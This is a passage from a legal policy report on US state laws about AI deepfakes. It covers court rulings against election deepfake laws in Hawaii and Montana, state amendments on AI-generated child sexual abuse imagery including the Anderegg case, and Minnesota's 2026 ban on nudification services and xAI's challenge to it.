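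Under strict scrutiny, the state would also have to prove that rebuttal is not enough. It offered two experts on that question. Provinzino excluded the declaration of one, Jeff Hancock of Stanford, because it cited sources that AI had invented. Law360's *Stanford AI Expert Reamed For Erroneous AI-Generated Brief* (2025) quotes her as saying that this "shatters his credibility with this court".

A court that followed the California opinion would probably strike the law down. A court more sympathetic to election rules might uphold its use against an obvious fraud, such as a message sent on the eve of a vote that uses a cloned voice to claim falsely that a candidate has withdrawn. The 2024 amendments help the state a little in either court, because the law no longer covers people who share deepfakes carelessly and applies for a shorter period before a general election.

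A criminal defendant could force a decision without any argument about delay or standing, but that would require a prosecution. The attorney for Franson's county told the court in 2024 that he had not investigated anyone under the law.

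## Hawaii, Montana and Massachusetts: election laws that ended or were blocked before revision

Minnesota judges rejected Christopher Kohls's challenge because they thought no reasonable person would take his labelled parodies for real. The Babylon Bee, which had also sued California, persuaded a federal judge in Hawaii that satire can fool people, and in January 2026 she barred the state from enforcing its election deepfake law. That September, another federal judge barred Montana from enforcing its law against one political committee. Massachusetts's law ended sooner than either of these was blocked, because legislators had set it to expire in less than three months. None of the three states had revised its law before it expired or was blocked.

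### Hawaii's nine-month ban

Hawaii Governor Josh Green signed Act 191 in 2024. The act, as quoted in the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii's *Order (1) Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), forbade anyone to "recklessly distribute" materially deceptive media "in reckless disregard of the risk" of harming a candidate's reputation or electoral prospects, or of changing how people vote. The media had to show someone doing or saying something that never happened, convince a reasonable viewer, and be made with AI or other "digital technology". They also had to be an "advertisement", which covered almost any message, paid or unpaid, that took a side on a candidate or ballot question, but not bumper stickers.

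The ban ran from the first working day of February in each even-numbered year until the general election. In 2026 that meant February 2 to November 3, more than twice as long as the 120-day pre-election period California chose in 2024. A first offence was a petty misdemeanour. The person in the fake could sue for damages, and so could any organisation representing voters whom the fake was likely to deceive.

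The Babylon Bee and Dawn O'Brien, a Honolulu resident who posts about politics, sued on June 4, 2025. O'Brien wanted to publish AI images of Donald Trump endorsing Green and of Green holding a sign that read "Satire and parody require labels". The state replied, as Minnesota had, that the law could not cover satire because no reasonable viewer would believe it. Judge Shanlyn Park disagreed because people had mistaken the Bee's stories for news, fact-checkers had investigated them, and O'Brien's pictures would look remarkably like Green.

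Ninth Circuit precedent also made standing easier to prove. A plaintiff there needs to show only that the law arguably covers her speech, and Park counted the officials' failure to promise not to prosecute against the state. The plaintiffs had waited almost a year to sue, but this could not hurt them as delay had hurt Mary Franson in Minnesota, because they asked for a final judgment instead of a preliminary injunction. They won that judgment on January 30, 2026, three days before the ban was due to resume.

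### Recklessness about a risk

The recklessness standard had improved Minnesota's law because it concerned only whether the clip was fake. Hawaii's Act 191 also applied the standard to the risk of changing votes, and people who post about an election usually hope to change votes. O'Brien told the court that she would act in reckless disregard of the risk that her posts would persuade people not to vote for Green.

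The state argued that this mental element limited the law, but Park thought it broadened it. Defamation and fraud typically require actual harm, she wrote, while Act 191 required only a "speculative and unquantifiable" risk of it. She also held the law unconstitutionally vague for the same reason. Speakers would have to guess how strangers might react to a joke, and officials deciding whether to prosecute would make their own guesses, influenced by their politics.

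Unlike Judge Mendez in *Kohls v. Bonta*, Park did not find that the law discriminated by viewpoint on its face, because Act 191 covered fakes that helped a candidate as well as fakes that hurt one. She expected it to discriminate in practice, since candidates don't sue over fakes that help them. The lack of facial discrimination made her more cautious about the facial challenge, so she also weighed the law's unconstitutional applications against its constitutional ones, as *Moody v. NetChoice* requires. The state's lawyer made this comparison easier by conceding that the law extended to a direct message seen by one person.

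### Exempt speakers and large labels

Broadcasters, cable operators and satellite companies were exempt unless they had helped create the fake. Online services that carried other people's content were liable only if they knew it was deceptive and intended to deceive a Hawaii resident. Park treated these exemptions as discrimination between speakers, a second ground for strict scrutiny. This reasoning creates a problem for legislators, because some exemptions, such as Minnesota's for broadcasters, are plainly sensible. The second ground made little practical difference in Hawaii, since the state had already admitted that Act 191 regulated speech by subject.

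To qualify for the disclaimer exception, a video had to carry a label that stayed on screen throughout, in letters at least as large as the largest other text. Audio needed a spoken disclaimer at the beginning and the end. Anyone who had altered an existing picture also had to cite the original source. On a meme with a headline across the top, the disclaimer would have to be at least as big as the headline. Park held that such a rule changes what the speaker is saying, and quoted Mendez's opinion in support.

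### Why the state lost

Park accepted that protecting elections is a compelling interest, although the record did not show that legislators had considered any example of a deepfake affecting an election. She considered three milder measures, and Hawaii lost because it could not show that they would fail.

Park thought counterspeech looked workable, even though the two sides' experts disagreed about it. This is the weakest step in the opinion because, as she noted, a judge who decides a case without a trial is not supposed to weigh conflicting evidence. Calvert (2026), in *Regulating Political Deepfakes*, welcomed the ruling, but he quotes the Supreme Court opinion behind the idea of counterspeech, which recommends more speech "if there be time". Hawaii's ban began in February, which made it hard for the state to argue that there was no time.

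The experts disagreed less about voter education. The state's witness agreed that people with better media literacy are more likely to spot political deepfakes, and objected mainly that teaching them would cost more than a ban. Park responded by citing the Supreme Court's rule that a state may not sacrifice speech for efficiency. But media literacy courses take years to reach most voters, so the experts' agreement is weaker evidence than she took it to be.

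The state had no good answer on existing law. Hawaii already forbids people to knowingly publish false information about a candidate's withdrawal or about when and where to vote, which covers some of the most damaging fakes anyone could release just before polling day. To defend the scope of Act 191, the state had also said in its briefs that much of what the law restricted was defamation, which suggested that it could rely on defamation law instead. This part of the ruling would probably have been enough to decide the case.

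Park barred the state defendants from enforcing Act 191 against anyone, whereas Mendez had protected only the plaintiffs. As in California, a candidate could still sue a satirist in state court, but would have little chance of winning.

### What Hawaii's legislators did

Hawaii's legislature had some warning. In October 2024, Mendez blocked most of California's 2024 law, which, like Act 191, was concerned with "electoral prospects" and required very large labels. The legislature then completed its 2025 session without fixing Act 191, and it was in session again when Park ruled.

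In July 2026 Green signed a law that lets people sue over harmful, realistic AI imitations of themselves that they did not authorise, for up to $25,000 per item plus punitive damages, according to Maui News' *Gov. Green signs bills targeting ‘deepfakes’* (2026). A second law regulates chatbots, particularly those that children use. Neither replaces the election ban, so neither counts as a revision of Act 191. A candidate whose voice was cloned might be able to sue under the first law, which would then work much like the narrower remedy Mendez had suggested, letting the person actually harmed sue.

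### Montana's milder law

Montana's legislature passed Senate Bill 25 (SB 25) in its 2025 session, at the request of an interim committee. The definition of a deepfake in the Montana Legislature's *SB 25* (2025) closely matches the one in the Public Citizen model law. It covers AI content that shows a candidate or party and is meant to damage their reputation or otherwise deceive voters. SB 25 was narrower than Act 191 in most respects.

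| | Hawaii, Act 191 | Montana, SB 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Anyone who distributes the media | People and groups "working in an official election capacity" who pay for or sponsor it |
| State of mind | Reckless disregard of a risk of harm or changed votes | Knew or should have known that it was a deepfake |
| Window | February to November of an election year | 60 days "of the initiation of voting" |
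| Satire | Not exempt | Exempt |
| Label on a video | As large as the largest text on screen | At least 4% of the picture's height |
| Repeat offences | Misdemeanour | Misdemeanour on the second finding, felony on the third |

A campaign that complies has to label its own advertisement as "significantly edited" by AI and as showing something that "falsely appears to be authentic or truthful".

The Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute, which represents Kohls and also brought the Montana case, reads the window as the 60 days before voting begins. If that is right, the rule stops applying when voting starts, and a fake released the night before election day needs no label. A court could instead read the window as covering time both before and after voting begins, which would close that gap.

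### Three complaints about mailers

Accountability in State Government, a political committee whose treasurer, Dan Bartel, is a former Republican legislator, sent mailers attacking Montana legislators' voting records. The Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Accountability in State Government and Dan Bartel v. Austin Knudsen* (2026) describes images of candidates with pride flags and preferred-pronoun pins, and one of a candidate pumping ten-dollar bills out of a gas pump. Jennifer Carlson, a former legislator, and Eric Albus, a sitting Republican legislator, were among those who complained to the state's Commissioner of Political Practices, according to Kiowa County Press' *Digitally altered political mailers spur lawsuit over Montana AI law*.

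Carlson complained on April 20, 2026. Nine days later the commissioner, Chris Gallus, wrote to Bartel about it, and on May 6 Bartel and the committee sued. On August 20, the day before a hearing on their request for a preliminary injunction, Gallus declared the mailers satire and said he would dismiss all three complaints. Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute accused the state of trying to avoid a ruling in its press release *Montana Election Regulator Concedes HLLI Client’s AI Political Mailers Are Protected Satire* (2026). The firm has an interest in that account, though the timing supports it.

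The satire exemption was therefore of limited use to the people it was meant to protect, because the commissioner took four months to apply it and the primary was over by then. It may also have been unclear whether the exemption applied, since a voter might believe that a candidate had worn a pronoun pin, even though nobody would believe in a pump that dispenses money. Senator Janet Ellis, the Democrat who sponsored SB 25, stressed in KTVQ's *Montana law restricting AI generated political content heard in federal court* that the committee had started with real photographs.

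### Why the Montana order matters

Judge Susan Watters granted the injunction on September 16, 2026. AI Challenge Watch, a site that tracks lawsuits against state AI laws, summarises her reasoning in *Accountability in State Government v. Knudsen*. She found that the promised dismissals did not end the dispute. She also found that the law restricted speech by content and viewpoint and, although it served a compelling interest, was not narrowly tailored, so it probably violated the First Amendment. *Federal court blocks Montana's AI campaign ad law* (Lutey, 2026) reports that the order let the committee run the advertisements it had planned for the general election.

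Ellis had defended SB 25 by saying that it "just requires disclosure". Legislators usually see labelling rules as the safe option, and the law firm Wiley's *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* (2026) calls them the most common type of state law on political deepfakes. The Montana order suggests that a label, a satire exemption and a short window may not be enough to save such a law.

The ruling's threat to other states' laws depends on how those laws are written. Like Act 191, SB 25 is a ban with a disclaimer exception, and its penalties rise to two years in prison. Its definition also singles out fakes meant to injure a candidate, which probably explains the finding on viewpoint. Any state that copied the model law's definition has the same problem. A rule that requires political committees to label every AI-made advertisement, flattering or hostile, avoids it. California passed such a rule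 in 2024, and the plaintiffs who challenged its other election laws did not challenge that one.

The order is also preliminary, and it protects only Bartel and his committee. Watters cited *Trump v. CASA*, a 2025 Supreme Court decision that generally stops federal judges from using injunctions to protect people who have not sued. Although she had just found the law probably unconstitutional, every other committee in Montana still had to label its deepfakes that autumn or risk a complaint.

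### Massachusetts lets its law lapse

The Massachusetts law ended without a lawsuit. Legislators enacted it in November 2024 and it expired on February 1, 2025, so it was in force almost entirely after the 2024 presidential election. It was never tested in a campaign season, and legislators had no evidence from it for deciding on a replacement.

The state's House of Representatives passed two new bills almost unanimously a year later, in February 2026. One would ban maliciously deceptive campaign media within 90 days of an election, and the other would require labels on AI-generated political advertisements. Curi and Deehan (2026) reported in *As states ban political deepfakes, Mass. lawmakers lag behind* that both bills were still in the Senate on August 26, and they expected the state to have no rules by election day. A Republican candidate for governor had already used a clone of Governor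 Maura Healey's voice in an Instagram advertisement. Any bill the Senate does not pass before the two-year session ends in early January 2027 will die, and the House will have to start again.

### How long each law lasted

| State | Enacted | What stopped it | Time from enactment | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Massachusetts | November 2024 | Its own end date, February 1, 2025 | Under 3 months | No law |
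| Montana | Spring 2025 | Preliminary injunction, September 16, 2026 | About 16 months | In force against everyone except two plaintiffs |
| Hawaii | Mid-2024 | Permanent injunction, January 30, 2026 | About a year and a half | In the statute book, but the state cannot enforce it |

Challengers in Hawaii and Montana needed about a year and a half to stop a law. Texas and California took two years or more to revise most of theirs, so an election law can easily reach a judge before legislators revise it. All the losses so far are in the Ninth Circuit, which includes California, Hawaii and Montana. Its generous standing rules let plaintiffs argue about free speech at once. Minnesota, in the Eighth Circuit, has kept its law without a ruling on the free speech question.

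Unlike the end date in Massachusetts, the one in California's AB 730 fell after two general elections and led to an extension. An expiry date makes legislators review a law only if it comes late enough for them to have learned something and when they are ready to vote. Montana's legislators will have their first chance to amend SB 25 when they meet in January 2027, with Watters's order to guide them and the next general election almost two years away.

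## Child sexual abuse imagery: amending old laws to cover AI images

When states extended their laws on child sexual abuse imagery to AI images, legislators voted almost unanimously in favour and hardly anyone organised against the changes. As of December 2026, no court appears to have struck down any of these amendments. The main legal difficulty comes from a 2002 decision in which the U.S. Supreme Court held that the First Amendment protects some computer-made sexual images of children who do not exist. In August 2026 a federal appeals court applied that decision to AI images that a man kept at home.

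### Laws that assumed a camera

Older laws treated this imagery as a record of abuse. The *Alabama Child Protection Act of 2024* removed a definition that depended on a depiction "of a live act, performance, or event". California's possession offence applied to images whose production "involves the use of a person under 18 years of age", according to LegiScan's copy of the bill that changed it. The possessor also had to know that the image showed a minor.

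An image generator can make a realistic picture of a child from a typed description, without any real child or live act. It also lets people who possess photographs of real abuse claim that a computer made them. Alabama's legislators complained that many defendants were already making this claim and were insisting that the state disprove it beyond a reasonable doubt.

States began amending their laws when AI images still accounted for a tiny share of child exploitation reports. They made up roughly 4,700 of the 36.2 million reports that the national clearinghouse received in 2023, according to *Synthetic Abuse, Real Consequences* (National Association of Attorneys General, 2026). *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* (Mai, Heine et al., 2026) cites a count by the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, in which AI-made abuse videos rose by 26,385% between 2024 and 2025,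 an increase that implies a very small starting number.

### What the Supreme Court protected in 2002

Judge Lee (2026) reviews the earlier cases in *United States of America v. Steven Anderegg*. In *New York v. Ferber* (1982), the Supreme Court let states ban sexual images of children even if the images are not obscene, because making them abuses a child and circulating them prolongs the harm. In *Osborne v. Ohio* (1990), it let states punish people for merely possessing such images at home. Both decisions rested on the harm to a real child.

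Congress went further in 1996 and banned any image that "is, or appears to be," of a minor engaging in sexual conduct. In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002) the Court struck down that ban. The government had offered four justifications:

- Abusers could use virtual images to seduce children. The Court answered that the government cannot ban speech fit for adults because children might see it.
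- The images encourage paedophiles to commit abuse. The Court found only a remote connection.
- A ban would help to destroy the market for real images. The Court thought this implausible, since few people would risk prosecution for abusing children if computer images sold as well.
- Prosecutors cannot easily tell virtual images from real ones. The Court held that the government may not suppress lawful speech in order to suppress unlawful speech.

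The decision did not change obscenity law. Under a 1973 test, material is obscene if the average person, applying community standards, would find that it appeals to a prurient interest in sex, if it depicts sexual conduct in a patently offensive way, and if it lacks serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value. The First Amendment does not protect obscene material, whether or not it shows a real person.

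Congress used that opening in the PROTECT Act of 2003. One section, § 1466A of the federal criminal code, covers obscene depictions of minors "of any kind", including drawings and cartoons, whether or not the child exists. The Senate's report on the legislation described a second route, in which prosecutors could make their case by showing that an image was "virtually indistinguishable" from a real minor, but a defendant who proved that no actual minor had been involved would have an absolute defence. *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (Hall and Carpenter, 2026) quotes the report's forecast that realistic virtual images would stay "prohibitively expensive" for the foreseeable future, a forecast that held for about twenty years.

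### Three kinds of image

Altered photographs of identifiable children are the easiest kind of AI abuse imagery for a state to ban. Nobody challenged the 1996 law's separate provision on these "morphed" pictures in the 2002 case, and the Court remarked that they affect real children and are closer to the images in *Ferber*. Tech Policy Press' *Court Rules That Constitution Protects Private Possession of AI-Generated CSAM* reports that most federal cases over AI imagery have involved modified pictures of actual children.

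A realistic image of a child who does not exist is much harder for lawmakers to address. The 2002 decision appears to protect such an image unless it is obscene, yet an investigator may be unable to tell it from a photograph of a crime.

An obvious drawing raises no problem of proof, and the government can ban it only if it is obscene. Eddie Seaton was convicted of receiving anime images of this kind. In 2025 the Eighth Circuit rejected his free speech defence because the First Amendment does not protect obscene images "regardless of whether the images depict real or fictional children" (quoted in CounselStack's *United States v. Eddie Seaton*). His lawyers, Hall and Carpenter, asked the Supreme Court in March 2026 to hear the case.

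### How the states amended their laws

WashU Law's list of state statutes shows that amendments in at least thirteen states took effect between January 1, 2024 and January 1, 2025. By January 2026, 28 states had banned creating AI-generated child sexual abuse material, according to a MultiState count reported in Davis (2026), *How Maine is wading into the regulation of explicit AI-generated images*. The wording varies. Arizona's House Bill 2678 requires an actual minor, while Arkansas, according to Orrick's *U.S. AI Law Tracker*, extended its law in 2025 to AI images "indistinguishable" from a child.

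In 2024 Alabama legislators deleted the requirement that the material be obscene, raised the age limit from 17 to 18, and added any "virtually indistinguishable depiction" to the definition of child sexual abuse material. The phrase covers an image that "a reasonable person would conclude is of an actual individual under 18". The chapter's main offences all use that definition, so the new phrase widened them all. Possession is a Class C felony, dissemination a Class B felony and production a Class A felony.

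Alabama's law requires a person to act "knowingly", which it defines to include reckless disregard of circumstances that suggest what the material shows. The state does not have to prove that the child exists or that the possessor knew whether the child was real. A defendant has a defence if the person in the picture was really an adult, but not if the defendant generated a wholly invented child. The 2003 Senate report had described a defence for invented children as the way to respect the Supreme Court's decision.

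**California.** AB 1831 extended existing offences to digitally altered and AI-generated material. The legislators were more careful than Alabama's. Their findings, in an amended version of the bill on LegiScan, call for a ban on artificial images of child abuse "that are obscene", and the definition of obscene matter in AGORA's *California AB 1831 (Crimes: Child Pornography)* follows the 1973 test. California already punished several offences involving real minors without proof of obscenity, so the findings suggest two standards, with proof of obscenity required when an image depicts no real minor.

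Texas Senate Bill 20, from 2025, made it a crime to knowingly possess or promote obscene visual material that appears to show a child, whether it is a photograph, a cartoon or an AI-generated image. WashU Law warns that prohibitions this broad may conflict with the 2002 decision. The obscenity requirement addresses much of that concern, but not for people who keep the material at home.

| Law | Altered picture of an identifiable child | Realistic image of no real child | Obvious drawing | State of mind |
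|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alabama, 2024 | Yes, if realistic | Yes, obscene or not | Probably not | Knowledge of the content, or recklessness about it |
| California, 2024 | Yes | Apparently only if obscene | Unclear | Knowledge |
| Texas SB 20, 2025 | If obscene; other Texas offences also apply | If obscene | If obscene | Knowledge |

Texas also revised its older statutes quickly. WashU Law lists amendments that took effect in September 2023 and September 2025, so legislators returned to the subject at the next regular session, as they did with sexual deepfakes of adults.

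### Why the amendments passed so easily

States already had laws against child sexual abuse imagery, with penalties and police units to enforce them, so legislators could extend those laws to AI images mostly by changing a definition. To ban election deepfakes, they had to create a new offence and decide whom it should cover.

Alabama's bill had its first reading on February 14, 2024, and the House passed it within eight days. The Alabama Attorney General's Office (2024) announced that the attorney general wanted to ensure prosecutions were "not lagging behind" offenders. A later release from the office says both chambers passed the bill unanimously, and LegiScan's *AL HB168* (2024) dates its enactment to April 24, ten weeks after the first reading. California's AB 1831 took eight and a half months, mostly because the state's legislative calendar is longer.

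Few people had a reason to fight these bills. NetChoice, a trade association of internet companies, has challenged other state internet laws as far as the Supreme Court, but its *California AB 1831* praised California for filling a gap in its law. Criticism came from civil liberties writers. Reason's *A Constitutionally Dubious California Bill Would Ban Possession of AI-Generated Child Pornography* attacked the bill while it was pending, but a magazine article was a small obstacle because legislators would have struggled to explain a vote against the bill to their constituents.

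Amending the laws quickly also created a practical problem. Developers may have to commit a crime to test whether a model can produce this material. Mai and colleagues found no federal or state exemption in the US that lets approved organisations run such tests. In England and Wales, a 2026 act lets the government authorise this testing, but the scheme is not yet operating. A few states have passed laws on the tools themselves. In 2026, for example, Minnesota banned services that make nude images.

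### Anderegg and the private home

In October 2023 Meta reported that an Instagram user had sent a minor what looked like AI-generated images of child abuse. Investigators traced the account to Steven Anderegg, a software engineer. According to prosecutors, he had installed Stable Diffusion on his laptop, added components that let it depict genitals, and produced hundreds of images of young children. They charged him under § 1466A with producing, distributing and possessing obscene images, and separately with sending obscene material to a minor. They conceded that none of the images showed a real child or could be linked to one.

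In February 2025 Chief Judge James Peterson of the federal court in western Wisconsin dismissed the possession charge and kept the other three. He relied on *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), in which the Supreme Court held that a state cannot punish someone merely for possessing obscene material in his own home. The government appealed, and on August 25, 2026 the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit affirmed the dismissal.

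The government argued that *Stanley* did not apply because Anderegg's computer and software had crossed state lines, but Judge Lee agreed with Peterson that the film reels in *Stanley* had almost certainly crossed them too. The government also argued that *Stanley* covers only obscene material about adults. Lee replied that the 1969 decision depended on where the man kept the films, not on their contents.

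That left *Osborne*, which allows a ban on possession at home to protect real children. The government argued that virtual images also endanger children, and repeated the four justifications the Supreme Court had rejected in 2002. The 2002 opinion had left room for evidence of a "significantly stronger, more direct connection" between virtual images and abuse, but the government supplied none. The judges looked at some of the research themselves and found it inconclusive. They had "some misgivings" about applying a decision that predates modern image generators, but considered themselves bound by it.

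The ruling concerns only one man's possession of obscene images of nonexistent children in his home, under one federal statute. Anyone who has such an image must have made or obtained it, and both can be federal crimes. In 2008 the Fourth Circuit upheld a charge of receiving twenty obscene cartoons over a computer, reasoning that *Stanley* covers possession only. So the right mainly helps a defendant when prosecutors can prove that he had the images but not that he made or received them.

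Generators that run on a laptop make that distinction harder to defend, because a person can make an image and possess it in the same room within seconds. If a man may keep an obscene picture at home, he can ask why he may not make it there for himself. Peterson let the production charge stand, and the Seventh Circuit did not have to consider it.

### The question the legislators left open

*Anderegg* does not decide whether any state law is valid, but a defendant charged in Texas with possessing obscene AI images at home could make the same argument. WBAP's *First Amendment Protects At-Home Possession Of AI Child Sex Abuse Images* (2026) describes the ruling as a potential constitutional test for Texas law.

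Alabama has a bigger problem because its legislators deleted the obscenity requirement. This made convictions easier but gave up the safest legal ground for banning images that depict no real child. The law now covers realistic images that are not obscene, which the 2002 decision protects even outside the home. It is still unsettled whether a state may ban such an image on the ground that nobody can tell it from a photograph of real abuse.

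In 2002, Justice Clarence Thomas wrote, concurring in the judgment, that if technology ever made it impossible to enforce the laws on real images, the government might have a compelling interest in regulating "some narrow category" of lawful speech. Alabama's legislature seems to have followed his opinion closely in its findings. It warned that the laws protecting actual children could become unenforceable, and concluded that the state must prohibit "a well-defined subcategory of images".

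Other findings in the Alabama act repeat arguments that the Court has rejected, including the claim that virtual images whet the appetites of child molesters. The most promising finding is a new one, that AI images harm real victims again because developers train models on pictures of their abuse. Lee made a similar point in a separate concurrence, which Judge Kolar joined. Lee cited a finding that a major training dataset contained hundreds of abuse images, and suggested that demand for AI images could therefore increase demand for real ones. If that is true, the 2002 decision's assumption that virtual images have no intrinsic connection to the abuse of children is wrong for at least some models.

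Lee thought the record in *Anderegg* was too thin to settle the matter, and Alabama's findings would not have helped him much because they are one-sentence assertions without evidence. Hawaii's legislators had the same weakness when they defended their election law, but they faced opponents, while nobody in Alabama was there to demand proof.

Two writers at the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, want the Supreme Court to revisit the subject. Lyons (2026), in *Court Decision Shines Light on AI-Generated Child Pornography*, argues that AI imagery on this scale warrants reconsidering the Court's 2002 reasoning. Calvert (2026), in *Modifying an Obscenity Law Exception Is a Must in the Age of GenAI*, argues that *Anderegg* shows the need for clearer principles. To win such a case, state prosecutors will need evidence about what the models were trained on and how much time investigators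 lose searching for children who do not exist.

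## Minnesota's 2026 ban on services that make nude images

Minnesota's House File 1606 (HF 1606), which Governor Tim Walz signed on May 7, 2026, forbids websites, apps and other services from letting users turn a picture of a real person into a realistic nude. The penalty is up to $500,000 for each use. MultiState's *Minnesota Bans Nudification Technology in First-of-Its-Kind Law* describes a shift from prohibiting harmful conduct to targeting the technology that makes it possible. States that punish people for making, keeping or sharing fakes have to find those people one at a time. Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, sued over Minnesota's law in July, and on October 2 a federal appeals court put it on hold.

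### From DeepNude to Grok

Nudification software is older than most deepfake laws. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) reports that DeepNude, a 2019 app that "undressed" people in photographs, had more than 95,000 active users. It could not make images of men because its developers had trained it only on images of women. Early face-swapping models took technical expertise to run, but by the 2020s anyone could upload a yearbook photograph to a nudification app and have a fake nude within minutes. Mai and colleagues cite a report that nudification websites attract more than 40 million unique visitors a month.

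On February 19, 2026, three women told a Minnesota House committee that a trusted friend had made pornographic fakes of them and dozens of other women. Jessica Guistolise said he had used a family photograph from her private Facebook account. Molly Kelly was six months pregnant when she found out, and stopped going to work because she did not know where the pictures were. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office recounts their testimony in its *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI's Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026). Minnesota's 2023 law on sexual deepfakes punishes sharing, so it is of little use to a victim who cannot show that anyone shared the picture. RAINN, which runs the National Sexual Assault Hotline, said in written testimony that more than half of victims do not know who targeted them.

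By then Grok had made the problem much more visible. Late in December 2025, a new feature on Musk's social network X let users edit a picture with Grok and post the result with one click. RAINN gave Minnesota legislators the same estimate that California's had used, of 3 million sexualized images in 11 days, or about 190 a minute. The study it cited estimated that 65% of the images made in that period were photorealistic and sexualized. Sexualized images include some that are not nude, so the figure does not show how many HF 1606 would have covered, though even one in ten would have been 300,000.

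Minnesota House of Representatives' *H. F. No. 1606* (2026) records that the bill was introduced on February 26, 2025, ten months before Grok's new feature, so Grok did not prompt it. But the bill did not leave its first House committee until March 2026, and the images probably helped it advance. The House passed it 132 to 1 in April, and the Senate passed it 65 to 0 six days later. Senator Erin Maye Quade, who had written the 2024 bill on election deepfakes, was one of its sponsors. Even the state's leading civil liberties group supported it, as ACLU of Minnesota's *HF 1606* (2026) shows.

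### What the law requires

The Minnesota Legislature's *Chapter 72--H.F.No. 1606* defines "nudify" as altering or generating an image or video so that it shows an intimate part that the original did not show. The result must be realistic enough for a reasonable person to believe that the body part belongs to an identifiable individual. A person can be identifiable from the picture or from personal information displayed with it. The state's criminal code defines "intimate part" as the genital area, groin, inner thigh, buttocks or breast.

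The law bars anyone who owns or controls a website, app, program or other service from letting a user "access, download, or use" it to nudify a picture, or from nudifying a picture for the user. It also bans advertising a service that does either.

The law exempts only software that requires the user's "technical skill", which it defines as substantial and individual technological or artistic skill and judgment in shaping the output. This protects Photoshop and similar programs, because a user who paints a convincing nude by hand does most of the work.

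The depicted person can sue for an injunction, up to three times her actual losses, punitive damages and legal fees. The attorney general can seek up to $500,000 for each unlawful access, download or use, and the money goes to organisations that help crime victims. Ten nudified pictures could therefore cost a company $5 million, compared with $100,000 in San Francisco's settlement with Briver.

HF 1606 leaves out most of the elements that are disputed under other deepfake laws. The state does not have to prove that anyone shared the image, that the depicted person objected, or that the company knew what its user was doing. Users are not liable under it, though the 2023 law still applies to those who share the images. Because the law uses the word "allow," a company could argue that it did not allow what it tried to block, but the state has not offered that reading in court.

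The act left the 2023 law's wording unchanged and put duties on different people, so it counts as a new law rather than a revision.

### Intent, design or function

Two other states also regulate the tools. The Texas Responsible AI Governance Act of 2025 prohibits developing or distributing an AI system with the "sole intent" of producing child sexual abuse material, and extends to intimate images of adults. Tennessee's HB 0769 makes it a crime to knowingly make, distribute or possess a tool designed for creating child sexual abuse material. Mai and colleagues classify the Texas law as a test of intent and Tennessee's as a test of design, whereas Minnesota's depends on what a service does. The difference matters most for products that also have legitimate uses.

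| Product | Texas: sole intent | Tennessee: design | Minnesota: function |
|---|---|---|---|
| App sold for undressing people | Probably covered | Covered only if designed for child imagery | Covered |
| General image model with weak filters | Not covered | Not covered | Covered whenever a user obtains a realistic nude |
| General model with downloadable weights | Not covered | Not covered | Unclear |
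| Downloadable variant trained to make nudes | Probably covered | Covered only if designed for child imagery | Probably covered |

All three approaches were written with dedicated undressing apps in mind, but only Minnesota's is easy to apply to them. The slogan "Undress Any Girl You Want", which RAINN quoted to legislators, leaves little doubt about the app owner's intent. A more careful owner could add a swimwear filter and a notice about consent, then deny that unlawful images were the sole aim. Texas could also pursue such owners under SB 441, its 2025 law on sexual deepfakes. In Tennessee, a prosecutor would have to show that an app that can undress anybody was designed for pictures of children.

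Grok is a general model with weak filters. xAI notes in its complaint that Grok can draw a dinosaur for a kindergarten class, so no prosecutor could prove that it was designed or solely intended to make abuse images. California's AB 621 does not cover it either. Under Minnesota's HF 1606, Grok's other uses do not matter. If a Minnesotan uploads a photograph of a clothed neighbour and gets back a realistic nude, the company has broken the law, however rarely that happens.

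Developers of open-weight models publish the weights, the numbers that training produced, so that anyone can run the model on their own computer. Under HF 1606, such a developer could argue that it no longer controls the copies. The state could answer that the law covers people who own software as well as those who control it, and that it mentions downloads by name. The exemption for technical skill probably would not help the developer much, because installing a program takes skill but does not shape the picture. The developer would have a better case if users had to retrain the model before it could make a convincing nude.

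Other people often do that retraining. Mai and colleagues cite a study that found 35,000 variants on public hosting platforms capable of making non-consensual images of individuals. HF 1606 probably covers anyone who publishes a variant for making nudes, but that person may be anonymous or abroad. A platform that only hosts the file would invoke Section 230, which the law expressly leaves intact. Penalizing a provider also can't remove copies that people have already downloaded. Steven Anderegg allegedly used such a modified model to make his images.

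Minnesota's ban works best against companies that run the model on their own servers. They can see and refuse each request, so it is reasonable to hold them responsible for the result. The ban is much less effective against software that nobody supervises, and a strict rule for hosted services may push some users towards such software.

### How far delay decided the first rulings

xAI sued Attorney General Keith Ellison on July 27, 2026, five days before the law took effect, and two days later asked for an emergency order. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* lists only First Amendment theories. The company did not plead Section 230, which X had used against Minnesota's election law. The omission makes sense, because Grok produces the picture itself.

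Judge Donovan Frank refused a temporary restraining order on July 31 solely because the company had asked for it nearly three months after Walz signed the law. Frank wrote in *Order* (2026) that such a delay "suggests that harm is not immediate", citing the January 2025 ruling on Mary Franson's delay in challenging the election law.

He refused a preliminary injunction on September 4, again mainly because of xAI's delay. He wrote that a company in real fear of irreparable harm "would have acted more quickly" (quoted in Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI's attempt to block Minnesota's AI nudification ban* (2026)). This time he also found that xAI had not shown that it would soon lose money or users, and that the public interest tipped "steeply" towards the state.

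xAI had also weakened its case by complying. Ticong (2026), in *Minnesota's AI 'Nudification' Law Already Changed Grok*, reports that xAI said it had disabled nudification for users in the state, and that its moderation of image-editing requests from Minnesota had risen by more than 10%. This suggests xAI could obey the law without withdrawing the product. Minnesotans may also have been refused some harmless edits, but the figure does not separate these from nudification requests.

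Frank did not decide whether the law violates the First Amendment. He said the case raised complex constitutional questions that needed a full examination, according to Outlook Business. xAI appealed the same day. Frank then declined to suspend the law during the appeal, again citing the delay (Miller, *xAI loses bid to freeze Minnesota AI 'nudify' law during appeal*, September 9, 2026).

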